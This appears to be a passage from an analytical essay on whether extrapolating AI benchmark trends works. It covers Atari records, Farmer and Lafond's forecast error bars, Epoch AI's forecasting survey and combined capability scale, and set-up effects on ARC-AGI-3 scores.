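In January 2017 Brundage called progress on Atari "fairly steady over time". On a logarithmic chart, the record from 2015 to 2019 can pass for a straight line. The yearly figures, under no-op starts and without UNREAL, look much less regular:

| End of year | Best median | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 172% | |
| 2016 | 172% | 0% |
| 2017 | 434% | 152% |
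| 2018 | 1,936% | 346% |
| 2019 | 2,041% | 5% |

The record grew by 86% a year on average, but in no single year did it grow by anything close to 86%.

Some of the apparent smoothness comes from plotting records. A record can only rise, so the chart leaves out every agent that did worse than an earlier one. Suppose the 62 algorithms that Aitchison and colleagues collected had shown no progress at all, with scores varying at random around a fixed level. The second would have a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of records is

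1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/62 ≈ 4.7

The curve has at least seven records and a 26-fold rise, so the progress was real. But the chart would still rise in steps if progress had been irregular, so its upward shape is poor evidence that progress was regular.

The curve also has few points, and they are closely related. Aitchison and colleagues counted 17 algorithms with full results. Of these, 16 came from Google or DeepMind, and many reuse parts of earlier ones. So one company's choices about what to work on and when to publish shaped most of the curve.

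Newer data have a similar weakness. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked 71 measurements of the kind that forecasters use. Of these, 52 came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, in human working time. The measurements were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 equally large sources (one divided by the sum of each source's squared share). The equivalent figure for the 17 Atari algorithms is 1.1, counting Google and DeepMind as one source. Another difference is that METR tests other organisations' models, whereas DeepMind's researchers mostly scored their own agents.

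The shape of the curve depends on the scale, so an exponential rise in the median is not the same as an exponential rise in skill. In a game where a good agent never dies, the agent can double its score without becoming more skilled, just by playing for twice as long. On the capped mean, which ignores anything above the human reference, MuZero would not have set a record because it scored lower than R2D2.

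### Do short extrapolations work?

The best argument for extrapolation is that Brundage's trend-based forecasts did better than those he based on expert opinion or on a field's popularity. He suspected he had heard mostly from optimistic experts because he spent time with people who worried about rapid progress. Popularity misled him because researchers are often drawn to problems that are hard as well as important. The result also fits earlier research on forecasting other technologies. Brundage reviewed that research in 2015 and reported that quantitative forecasts generally do better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones.

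More recent evidence also favours short extrapolations. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted test scores for the end of 2025:

| Test | Best score at first | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
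| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were close on two tests and off by 7 to 20 points on the others. The largest miss was on Cybench, which Epoch AI thinks was partly because some forecasters did not extrapolate the existing trend. But the survey did not test extrapolation alone, because forecasters could use any reasoning they liked. Some also had newer baselines, since OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath around the time of the survey.

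A trend forecast should at least do better than assuming that nothing will change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares several methods of predicting language models' test scores. For yearly forecasts, using the latest score as the prediction gave an average error about a third lower than using the average of all past scores. For monthly forecasts, every method that modelled the trend did better than using the latest score.

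The Atari record gives a less favourable result. Suppose that at the end of each year a forecaster had taken the average growth rate since 2015 and applied it to the latest record:

| Forecast for the end of | No change | Trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 434% | 690% | 1,936% |
| 2019 | 1,936% | 4,340% | 2,041% |
| 2020 | 2,041% | 3,790% | 2,358% |
| 2021 | 2,358% | 3,980% | 2,358% |

Over the four years, the trend forecast was closer than a forecast of no change only for 2018, when both were far too low. Four years are too few to reject trend forecasts in general, and predicting no change would have failed badly on all five tests in Epoch AI's review. But the evidence for short extrapolations comes more from those newer tests than from Atari.

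### How large should the error bars be?

Brundage thought that better forecasts would include error bars, and he pointed to a method that Farmer and Lafond (2015) developed in *How predictable is technological progress?* They studied the costs of products such as transistors, solar panels and plastics. They used the logarithm of each cost, so that equal percentage changes count equally, and modelled it as a random walk with drift:

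this year's value = last year's value + average yearly change + random shock

Shocks are permanent in this model, so the year after an unusually good one starts from the new level. People usually fit a straight line through the data instead, which assumes that the technology will return to the line.

Farmer and Lafond then worked out how wrong a forecast is likely to be:

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

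Here m is the number of past yearly changes, K is their standard deviation and τ is the number of years ahead. The first τ in the last bracket accounts for future shocks. The τ²/m term accounts for error in the estimated average change, which affects the forecast more the further ahead it goes. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) adjusts for the error in estimating K from a short history.

They tested the method by forecasting from earlier dates, using only the data available then. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of costs. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as its simple version predicts, because good years tend to follow good years. A version that allowed for this matched the results well.

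The first difficulty for Atari is that there is too little data. The formula needs more than three yearly changes, since the fraction becomes infinite at m = 3. When Brundage made his 2017 forecasts, there were year-end records for 2015 and 2016, which give only one change. Monthly records wouldn't solve this, because the formula assumes that shocks follow a bell curve, while most months would show no change and a few would show large jumps.

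By the end of 2019 there were four yearly changes, just enough to use the formula. In logarithms they were 0, 0.93, 1.50 and 0.05, with an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.72. For a forecast one year ahead, the expected squared error is

0.72² × 3/1 × (1 + 1/4) ≈ 1.96

The square root is 1.40, and e^1.40 is about 4, so a typical forecast would be too high or too low by a factor of four. The ranges below use the error distribution that Farmer and Lafond derive, which has long tails when data are scarce:

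| Forecast made at the end of 2019 | Central forecast | Typical error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the end of 2020 | 3,800% | 4 times | 290% to 50,000% |
| For the end of 2024 | 45,000% | 66 times | 20% to 100 million % |

The actual record stayed near 2,400%, well inside both ranges, but the five-year range is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Its lower end is also impossible, since a record can't fall below the 2,041% already reached. The ranges would be even wider if they allowed for good years tending to follow good years.

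Transistor costs have been more predictable than the Atari median. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year for decades, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The Atari median rose slightly faster, but its standard deviation was three times as large. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies tend to improve less regularly, but their fitted line gives a standard deviation of only about 0.5 for a technology improving at the Atari median's rate.

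They also stress the need for units that keep the same meaning over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity more or less does, but a television does not, because televisions have improved so much. The median Atari score is more like the television. The game ranked 29th of the 57, which sets the median, changes from one agent to the next, so an extra 100 points may come from a different game each time.

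### Do extrapolations work because methods improve steadily?

Forecasting the best score involves forecasting how much laboratories will spend, because scores can rise without much improvement in methods. Brundage's median forecasts for 2017 came true because Ape-X used far more hardware and game experience than earlier agents. Dorner attributes about half of the rise in scores up to 2020 to extra experience.

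That spending could not have kept growing at the same rate. The largest number of frames per game doubled about every seven months, up to Agent57's 90 billion in March 2020. If this had continued until October 2026, an agent would need

90 billion × 2^(79/7) ≈ 225 trillion frames

for each game. At MuZero's speed of 460,000 frames a second, a single game would take 15 years.

Progress was no steadier when the number of frames stayed fixed. With 200 million frames, the best median rose by 30% in the two years to October 2017, from 172% to 223%. It more than tripled over the next two years, to 731%. Dorner's 23-month doubling time averages over a slow period and a fast one.

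Farmer and Lafond observe that every technology has its own history of good and bad years, yet long-term trends are often consistent enough to forecast without knowing that history. This supports extrapolating a trend without knowing its causes, and the argument is strong when many independent efforts contribute to the trend, as with the price of solar panels. It is weaker for Atari, where a few teams at one company could end the trend by choosing another goal. Brundage suggested measuring how much progress AI makes for a given amount of research effort, data and hardware, and how fast those inputs are growing. With such figures, a forecaster could at least see when an input was about to run out.

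Even a trend with known causes can run into a hard limit. Dorner's simulated walking robot, which on trend would need only a single frame within six and a half years, is an example. The number of frames needed to reach a modest walking score halved about every five months. Six and a half years is 78 months, or 15.6 halvings, which implies a starting point of about 50,000 frames:

50,000 / 2^15.6 ≈ 1

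Five months later, the program would need half a frame. The trend must slow well before then, but the fitted curve doesn't show when.

The Atari trend would take longer to run into the same problem. Rainbow needed 7 million frames to match DQN, and that number would have to halve about 23 times to reach a single frame. At one halving every 11 months, that would take 21 years. The Atari trend therefore looks more believable than the robot's mainly because it started further from the limit.

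### Would other AI abilities behave alike?

Researchers can only plot a curve for an ability that people keep measuring, and people tend to keep measuring abilities where they see progress. Dorner chose Atari and simulated robots partly because they were popular and partly because programs could achieve partial success on them. He warns that popularity probably correlates with sustained progress. Such a choice leaves out less popular tasks, such as a set for physical robots published in 2018. It had only 31 citations when Dorner checked, and only one of the citing papers reported a result on it, which is too little data to plot a curve.

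Farmer and Lafond's sample has a similar limit. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. This made sense because they wanted to forecast improving technologies, but their results therefore don't show that a technology chosen at random will improve predictably. The Atari record up to 2019 would only just have qualified, because a technology with no real trend would produce growth that strong about 9% of the time by their test, and their cut-off was 10%.

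Even the 53 technologies in the final sample improved at very different rates. Costs fell by about 1% a year for gas cookers and by more than 50% a year for DNA sequencing. The same method for estimating errors worked across technologies, but each technology's rate of improvement had to be measured separately. If AI abilities also improve at different rates, the Atari curve can't replace a separate measurement of progress in, say, programming or robotics.

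For some abilities, there is no progress yet to measure. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but poor for tasks that it can't do at all. He cites a 2016 table of what AI could do, which did not mention answering questions, writing programs or mathematics. Atari had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Ordinary agents scored close to zero on Pitfall! for years, so extrapolating from their scores would have predicted another score near zero. Agent57 then beat the human reference score on the game.

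Erdil expects people who extrapolate to underestimate future AI, because they leave out abilities that have not appeared yet. But on the Atari median, extrapolation led to a large overestimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes both kinds of error to the assumption of continuity, which keeps extrapolation from predicting breakthroughs or plateaus.

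Good forecasts of test scores also don't guarantee good forecasts of AI's effects. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

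### Many tests on one scale

Forecasters can now avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI combines about 40 tests and 200 models on a single scale, so the curve can continue when researchers switch tests. Each model gets a number for its capability, and each test gets one for its difficulty and one for how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model far below a test's difficulty scores near the minimum and a model far above it scores near 100%, so the test separates only the models in between. Forecasters can compare models that took different tests as long as results from other models link those tests.

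On this scale, the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the scale, reports that the same method applied in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress. Epoch AI also combines the scale with data on training compute to estimate how much progress comes from better software, and finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. No one made a similar compute estimate for the Atari curve.

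Using the single scale still means assuming that one number can describe a model's capability, and any faults in the tests affect the scale too. Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests without making them better at other things.

Results from different versions of a test are also hard to join into one series. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both an old and a new version of its task collection. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, so joining the two series without adjustment would make progress seem to speed up. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a difference half that size would take about 31 models measured on both versions. Atari has the same problem, since the median rose 10.7-fold from DQN to MEME on the older tests but 14-fold in Clark and colleagues' table, which used sticky actions.

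Even a single version of a test can give very different results depending on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI model into unfamiliar interactive games with no stated rules or goals, much as DQN faced Atari. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted one also keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

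| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newer model's 100%. The model's 70.3% is an ARC Prize result that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. From one model to the next, the score rose by 7.6 points on the standard set-up and by 0.1 on the adapted one. Comparing the older model's standard score with the newer model's adapted score would give a rise of 37 points. Higher spending doesn't explain the difference between the set-ups, at least for GPT-6 Astra, whose adapted run cost $19,000 and whose standard run cost $26,000. A forecast of the best ARC-AGI-3 score therefore has to specify the set-up, just as a forecast of the best Atari median has to specify the starting conditions and the number of frames.
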